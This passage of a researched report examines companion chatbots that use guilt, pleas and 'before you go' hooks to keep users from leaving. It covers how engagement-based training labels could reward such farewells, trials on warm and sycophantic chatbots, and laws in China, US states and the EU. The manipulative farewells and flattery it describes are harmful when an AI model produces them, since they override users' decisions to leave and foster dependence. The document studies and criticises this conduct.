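| Curiosity | 43.0 | 35.6 | 17.2 |
| Leaving too soon | 47.9 | 39.2 | 16.2 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 52.0 | 20.5 |
| Guilt | 70.0 | 62.1 | 31.0 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 | 37.4 |

Guilt and restraint made people readier to quit, complain and sue. Pressure made them readier to quit and complain, but not to sue. The curiosity hook did not differ detectably from the neutral answer on any of the three measures, although it had kept people talking longest in Study 2.

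A neutral score of 46 is high for a company that has done nothing wrong. The researchers had replaced the warm goodbye of Study 2 with "Okay. That's all for now", and some readers may have disliked how curt it was. A warmer goodbye might have scored lower and made the hook look worse. The safer conclusion is that the hook put people off no more than a curt goodbye did.

People rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral answer but didn't hold it against the company. In his interview with Karpas, De Freitas called tactics that people fail to recognise "particularly pernicious" and suggested that regulators might want to define which tactics are acceptable.

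HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announced a talk by De Freitas, summarises the research and adds a finding that the earlier paper lacks: "perceived manipulative intent suppresses curiosity-driven engagement". In other words, people who think the companion is trying to keep them are less easily drawn in by its unfinished sentence. The summary calls this a cognitive defence but gives no figures, so it is unclear how many people it protects. The defence may matter most over time, because participants in both live experiments met the hook only once, and a user who hears "before you go" every night may start to recognise it.

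According to the same summary, manipulative farewells increase people's intention to quit. In Study 4, guilt, restraint and pressure had this effect, but the hook and "You're leaving already?" did not.

### Chai's label applied to the goodbyes

Chai's simplest label in 2023 gave a reply a 1 if the user wrote back and a 0 if not. Study 2 measured almost exactly this, so its results can show which farewells such a label would have rewarded. De Freitas and colleagues did not calculate this, and they published averages rather than the share of people who wrote back, but the averages and standard deviations set limits on that share.

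Let N be the number of messages a person sends after the companion's answer. The answer earns a positive label when N is at least 1. Everyone who writes back adds at least one message to the total, so the share of people who do can't be larger than the average:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ mean.

The neutral goodbye had a mean of 0.23, so at most 23% of neutral goodbyes would earn a positive label.

The standard deviation (SD) gives a limit in the other direction. If only a few people wrote back, they must have sent a great many messages each to produce the average, and the spread would then be wide. A moderate spread therefore means that a fair number of people wrote back. The exact relation is

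P(N ≥ 1) ≥ mean² / (mean² + SD²).

At least 51% or so of the curiosity hooks would earn a positive label (3.60² / (3.60² + 3.55²) = 12.96 / 25.56), more than twice the highest possible share for the neutral goodbye.

For the guilt appeal, the two inequalities give a range from about 15% to 93%, too wide to compare with the neutral goodbye. The researchers' reading of the chats narrows it. For each manipulative answer, they found 50 people who had written back, and the degrees of freedom in their statistical tests imply that 199 people received the guilt appeal. So at least 25% of them wrote back, slightly more than the maximum of 23% for the neutral goodbye. By the same reasoning, about a quarter or more wrote back after each of the other three tactics.

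In this sample, every manipulative farewell would have earned more positive labels than the neutral one. For guilt, the two worst cases are only about two percentage points apart, so another sample could give a different result if the true shares were near those limits.

Chai got longer conversations by using a stricter label, which required two more messages. At most 11.5% of the neutral goodbyes could meet that label, since everyone who meets it adds at least two messages to the total. Applying the second inequality to the messages after the first shows that at least about 35% of the hooks would meet it. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether guilt would also beat the neutral goodbye under this label, since many people who answered the guilt appeal may have stopped after a second goodbye.

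### What each metric would reward

All five tactics look like improvements when judged by session length, because each one added messages and time. The hook added the most messages, with 3.4 extra per goodbye, and guilt added the fewest, with 0.7.

How easily a company would notice these effects depends on how it uses session length. Suppose people send 11 messages per conversation, roughly the figure at Chai in 2023, and say goodbye in 12% of conversations, as Flourish's users did. Answering every goodbye with the curiosity hook would then lengthen the average conversation by about 3.7%, and answering with guilt would lengthen it by about 0.8%. Chai's tests of star ratings had a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a test of that size could easily miss the effect of guilt. Labeling each reply avoids this problem because the company can compare replies to goodbyes with one another. If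 companions learned to plead because companies optimized for session length, they more likely learned it from training on individual replies than from A/B tests of whole versions.

If people who say they would quit really do, chatbots that use guilt or restraint to stop users leaving might have lower retention. That would help explain why rewarding only continued chats did the least for retention in Chai's thirty-day test. It would also give some support to Beauchamp's claim that customers leave apps that try to cheat them.

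The curiosity hook doesn't clearly hurt either measure. It lengthens the chat, and people who read about it were no more inclined to quit. A company that tracked both measures, believing that watching retention protected its users, could still end up with a companion that routinely uses the hook to prolong chats. Beauchamp's argument fails here because people won't leave over a tactic that doesn't bother them.

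Only 15.5% of the manipulative replies in the audit used hooks, which should have been the most common tactic if companies had selected farewells for session length. Guilt and protests that the user was leaving too soon, the two tactics that prolonged chats least, made up more than half. That pattern looks more like a model imitating needy characters in fiction than one tuned to keep people typing. It isn't decisive, because hooks may have been rare among the models' replies before any selection.

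### Paid strangers and a scripted exit

The experiments show that these farewells can prolong a chat, since the researchers assigned them at random and the effect of the hook appeared twice. The effect could be larger or smaller in a real app.

Participants said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, and they had set aside time for a paid study. Someone who has to catch a bus will probably be harder to keep talking. Some participants may also have thought that answering Jessie was part of the task, though the neutral group, which had the same instructions, rarely wrote anything more.

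Attachment could push the effect the other way. Participants had no shared history with Jessie to lose and no reason to believe she would be hurt. By contrast, Chen and Hiniker's interviewee who second-guessed her decision to delete an app was saying goodbye to a companion she knew.

Study 4 is further from real use because people judged a single message from a fictional company. Someone who is fond of a companion may forgive a plea that a stranger finds creepy, or even welcome it. People can also answer 70 out of 100 on a question about quitting and then not quit. No company has published what happens to retention when its characters start or stop pleading, and only that data would show how much of the stated intention turns into churn.

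### Wanting more and liking less

The live experiments lasted 25 minutes at most. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults for a longer randomised trial, in which people talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers wanted to distinguish "liking", the pleasure people take in an experience, from "wanting", the desire to seek or continue it. Engagement metrics don't separate the two. Liking and wanting usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less.

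To vary how hard the chatbot tried to befriend people, the researchers used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations as it reads and writes. If h stands for those internal numbers and v for the vector, the altered model uses

h′ = h + λv,

where λ (lambda) is the dose. They trained the vector on pairs of warm and cold replies and applied it to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. At a positive dose, the chatbot expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the relationship. At a negative dose, it was cold and formal. Each participant had one of five doses from −1 to +1 for the whole month. Unlike a written instruction, the dose held steady when simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner.

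After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

People with a warm chatbot felt sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and the gap grew over the month. They also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, by about 6 points. Yet the warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). People who had emotional conversations for a month ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than people who spent the month debating British policy.

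Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers associate with dependency. That figure alone means little, because random ups and downs would put some people in every category. Comparing the groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the warm chatbot also discussed emotional subjects. The estimate of one in 23 is only just distinguishable from chance.

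A moderate dose of warmth (λ = 0.5) produced the most engagement and also the most attachment, while the full dose put people off. Companies that tune a companion for engagement would therefore be more likely to settle near the level that attaches people most strongly than to push its warmth to extremes. When the researchers scored 100 existing models on the same scale, the median for models released in 2025 was about 0.28.

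At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot if they chose, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as among people in a parallel study who had talked to it only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. Those who said goodbye also reported far more sadness at parting. The farewell evidently meant something to many of them, which fits the courtesy that people showed Jessie. A chatbot doesn't have to be curt to avoid a clinging farewell, and coldness can upset people too. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses.

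The trial has limits as a guide to companion apps. Participants earned £12 an hour and a bonus for completing each week, so their return wasn't evidence of attachment, and the evidence for wanting the chatbot comes mostly from self-reports. The warm versions were also much more sycophantic in a standard test, so flattery may explain some of the apparent effect of friendliness. The researchers chose the warmth themselves, so the trial shows how such a chatbot affects people but not whether training on engagement would produce one.

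Two signals that companies use, user ratings and return visits, would both have favoured the warm versions. Ratings collected early would have done so by more than people's later opinions justified, and return visits driven by wanting would have done so with no benefit to anyone's wellbeing.

### Time spent and loneliness

Time in the app is no better a measure of benefit, judging by a four-week trial from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

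People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. After adjusting for their starting scores, those who spent longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more signs of problematic use.

These figures don't show that the extra time caused the harm, because participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a lonely month may have talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness during the trial may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The evidence is still strong enough to reject the assumption that heavier use is a sign that people are being helped.

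People given the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for the text group. At equal daily use, they were less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though this advantage faded with longer use. A design that raises engagement isn't automatically worse for people. But comparing the groups at equal use leaves out part of the voice's effect, because the voice itself increased the time people spent talking.

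*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a chatbot-free group, which Fang and colleagues lacked, and a neutral chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery lacked. Its longest study randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none at all. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 sessions with it. The main finding was that, over time, the flattering chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding.

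About 84% of the people with a chatbot completed every session, and dropout did not differ significantly among the three versions. Many probably continued because they were paid. Still, a company that compared only how many people stayed would have seen little difference between the versions, because the flattery harmed conversations outside the app.

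## Rules on engagement goals and on leaving a companion chat

A curiosity hook lengthens chats without making people noticeably more inclined to quit, so a company that watches only its metrics has no reason to remove it, though a law could provide one. Lawmakers can restrict the goals a company builds a companion to meet, restrict how the companion answers a user who is leaving, or require warnings and crisis help. China now does all three for users of every age. American states began with warnings and crisis help, and those that have gone further have done so for minors.

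### China: dependence as a forbidden goal

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking and that keep up an emotional exchange with the public in China. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are not covered unless they involve that kind of exchange.

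Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or lead them into addiction or dependence, according to a full Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). But the Measures don't mention reward signals or retention. A company that trained its characters on whether users write back could answer that it was aiming for enjoyable conversation and that any dependence was a side effect. GPT-4o became flattering without anyone at OpenAI setting flattery as a goal, and a ban on goals is poorly suited to that kind of accident. A company's own words might be better evidence of its goals. MiniMax, which runs the companion app Xingye in China, has written about deepening emotional bonds as a way to keep users, and a regulator could read that as a description of good storytelling or of the forbidden goal.

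Article 8 comes closest to a rule on flattery. It bars providers from pandering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. The Japanese translation and the English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) both join these elements with "and". Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) treats the damage to relationships as an alternative. Under the "and" reading, a regulator would have to show that a flattered user had become dependent and had also grown apart from other people. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, a single approving conversation made people less willing to repair a relationship, with no dependence involved.

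Article 19 requires providers to offer an easy way to leave. When a user asks to leave through on-screen controls, by voice, by typing a keyword or in a similar way, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. This applies regardless of what the character says or what the company intended. An earlier draft, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarised, already required providers to keep exits clear. The draft also banned services that simulate an elderly user's relatives, but the final text only requires guidance and risk warnings for older users.

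Providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial authorities before launching such a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that a provider has done this before listing its app. Fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan when someone's life or health has been harmed. Regulators can also suspend the service, which is a more serious threat to a large company.

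### What the Chinese companies did

The biggest companies removed custom characters from their general assistants. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June. According to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, Alibaba removed Qwen's human-like agents on 10 July, and ByteDance removed Doubao's persona feature on 15 July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million.

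Some users had talked daily for two years to a character they regarded as a lover, and others had modelled theirs on a partner or relative who had died. Users had about ten days' notice. Just Security found users mourning the characters on the social platform Rednote, while some parents were relieved.

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its companion app. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated the day the Measures took effect, says only that the app "may" require age verification. Four characters remain in the app's mode for minors, three teachers and a homework helper. Smaller companion apps kept running. The companies' first response was therefore to move emotional chat out of their assistants, and users who followed it to another app may still meet clingy characters. These accounts describe which features disappeared, but not how the remaining characters respond when a user says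 goodbye.

### California's missing clause

An early version of California's Senate Bill 243, reproduced in LegiPlex's comparison of drafts, would have regulated engagement directly. It required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates." The clause covered adults as well as children. Chai's continuation label records whether a user responds, so a companion trained on that label would have been an obvious target. The clause was also very broad, since even asking a user how an exam went encourages a response.

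An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association among the bill's opponents, and the state's child psychiatrists among its supporters. The version it analyzed also required regular outside audits, with a published summary. The bill's digest on CalMatters has a requirement to notify users that they are talking to a machine instead of the engagement clause.

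The signed text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has neither the clause nor the audits. It requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also send a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. None of these requirements prohibits a character from begging an adult or a child to stay. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

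New York's companion law, S-3008C, has a similar scope. Operators must detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer.

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which his parents are suing, publicly supported the bill, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law replaces SB 243's duties towards minors. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child's companion chatbot can't send push notifications, and use is limited to one hour per session and two hours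 per day. Long-term memory is off by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings.

Those defaults limit the gain from clinging but don't define clinging. A character may still persuade a child to stay for ten more minutes, but not past the hour, and it can't call the child back with a notification. Switching off memory may also help, because it removes the kind of notes that Williams and colleagues' chatbot used to pick its targets.

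The operator must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, and take measures against certain chatbot conduct. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) reports that companies also face independent child safety audits, the first such requirement in the country. An auditor who asked for the reward signal could learn much more than a user could.

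### Washington names the techniques

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its strictest section applies when an operator has aimed the chatbot at minors or knows that a user is under 18. The operator must then take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user".

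The bill lists eight examples, including prompting a minor to return for emotional support, excessive praise designed to foster attachment, imitating a romantic partner, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. Another is the behaviour described in the farewell audit: "Simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down their use, or delete their account.

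This item depends only on what the character writes and when, so it covers a plea whether the model learned it from novels or from an engagement reward. Several other items cover statements "designed" to have some effect. A company could argue that nobody designed a reply its model had learned to produce. A court might accept that, or decide that choosing replies because they keep people typing is a form of design.

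As introduced in the Washington State Legislature, the bill told operators to prohibit the techniques outright, but only for users they knew to be minors. The final version requires only reasonable measures, but it also covers chatbots aimed at minors. Under that standard, a single plea for a user to stay may not be a violation. A company that rewarded replies for keeping users in the chat and never tested how its characters say goodbye would have a harder time arguing that its measures were reasonable.

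A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that individuals can sue. Oregon's SB 1546, which takes effect the same day, also addresses manipulative techniques used on minors, including reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warned companies that complying with SB 243 would not be enough in either state.

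### The Federal Trade Commission and the European Union

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to answer questions about their chatbots' use as companions. The FTC asked how they tested for harm, informed parents, limited effects on children and made money from user engagement. The orders collect information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Just Security reported that nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

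The FTC's question about money was the most likely to reveal how companies use engagement. If the FTC publishes the answers, researchers could compare what companies reward with what their characters do.

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, for adults as well as children. Article 5 covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A system can fall under the ban because of its effect, even if distortion was not its objective, so Article 5 fits behaviour that emerged in training better than China's Article 10 does. But a single unwanted "before you go" message does not amount to significant harm.

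### One farewell under each rule

When a user types "I'm about to take off now," a companion character might answer, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." This hook kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. No court or regulator has ruled on it, so the table gives the most natural reading of each text.

| Rule | If the user is an adult | If the user is a known minor |
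|---|---|---|
| China, Article 19 | Forbidden if the message counts as a request to exit | The same, and virtual partners and relatives are forbidden altogether |
| Washington HB 2225 | Allowed | Arguable |
| California SB 243, early draft | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| California SB 243, as signed | Allowed | Allowed |
| New York S-3008C | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Allowed unless significant harm is likely |

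The result under the Chinese rule depends on what counts as a request to leave. An app could recognise only a button and the word "exit", and treat "I'm about to take off now" as ordinary conversation. The article's open-ended list of ways to ask suggests a broader reading. But a user may type "good night" as a line in a story, and ending the chat then would spoil the scene. The app could instead show a button to end the chat, and the character would send nothing more unless the user chose to stay.

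Washington's list covers simulated distress, loneliness, guilt and abandonment, and the hook about a secret simulates none of them. A lawyer for a child's family could point out that the list only gives examples, or that the hook discourages the child from taking a break. The company could reply that a secret prolongs a conversation, not an emotional relationship. "Please don't leave, I need you!" would be an easy case, but such appeals were a minority of the manipulative replies in the 2025 audit.

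A company could therefore comply with the clearest part of Washington's list and still end up with longer chats, because the hook prolonged them far more than guilt did. If staff filtered out pleas but kept rewarding replies that users answer, training could favour the hook instead. A rule on exits avoids this problem because it covers both pleas and the hook.

### Who would have to reveal the training

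None of these companion laws requires a company to tell users that it rewards chatbot replies that users respond to. Washington requires companies to publish their crisis procedures and the number of referrals they made. From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report limited to similar information.

China requires companies to disclose more, though mostly in confidence. The safety assessment covers how a company processes training data, how many users it has, how old they are and how long they stay. Providers also file details of their algorithms under an older regulation on recommendation systems. The assessment has no separate heading for emotional dependence, as Just Security notes, so a regulator would have to infer it from the other answers.

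Article 16 requires a company to get users' separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal information from their chats. Users asked for this consent would learn that a model may be trained on what they confided, but not that the model gets a higher score when they write back after saying good night.

A lawsuit might uncover more, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. A regulator that can demand answers, as Australia's eSafety demanded them from Chai, could also ask for a reward model's scores on plain goodbyes and on goodbyes that plead with the user to stay. The company could provide those scores without publishing its users' chats.

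### Vague terms and devoted characters

Critics of these laws say that their central terms are too vague to follow. Just Security concedes part of this, since comfort that is harmless to one person may amount to dependence in another. In China, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) complain in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precision regulation of human-like AI interaction services and how to achieve it") that concepts are poorly defined and that it is unclear which companies in the supply chain carry the duties. They propose a general definition backed by a list of examples. They also object that the Measures identify vulnerable users by a single standard, and propose considering a person's mental state. An age limit would miss people such as Williams and colleagues' gameable users, who were dependent on the chatbot.

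Some rules are vaguer than others. "Excessive" praise will be hard to define in court, but a character that keeps talking after a user has asked to stop is much easier to recognise. In the two audits, researchers agreed more readily on manipulative farewells than on dark patterns across whole apps.

The laws also face a free speech objection, which could decide whether they survive in the United States. CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that critics called California's September package a "First Amendment nightmare". Newsom answered that the laws target features, such as endless scrolling, and not content. That defence works for a time limit or a ban on notifications. It works less well for Washington's list, because whether a character has simulated loneliness depends on the words it uses. A duty to end the session on request would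 be easier to defend, since it applies whether the chatbot's farewell is kind or cruel.

Some adults also want a devoted or even possessive character, and Linky has a "Yandere" category for them. In *A view from DC*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that chatbot bills "seek to regulate loneliness" and to define a healthy synthetic relationship. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedded values and procedural defence"), sees regulation of the relationship as the main difference between the United States and China. In her account, the New York and California laws leave the relationship to the user's own choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's draft treated users as vulnerable and regulated the relationship itself.

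Respecting adults' choices is a good reason to let them pick a jealous character, but a weaker reason to let the character ignore a request to stop. Most people who answered Jessie's manipulative farewells were still trying to leave. An app could let a character be as possessive as the user likes within the story and still end the chat when the user asks. The Chinese shutdowns show the risk of cruder methods, because in ten days people lost companions they had become attached to.

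Others think the laws do too little. Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, told Washington legislators that the most powerful manipulative technique is a chatbot's use of "I", which the bill does not restrict (*HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*). His argument implies changing the whole product, since banning the first person would end most role-play, including the kind that users seek out and can leave without trouble. The bioethicist Jodi Halpern, supporting SB 243, argued in a California State Senate press release that companies' engagement techniques were creating dependency and even addiction in children and other vulnerable people. Her argument is a reason to regulate those techniques, but the signed law does not.
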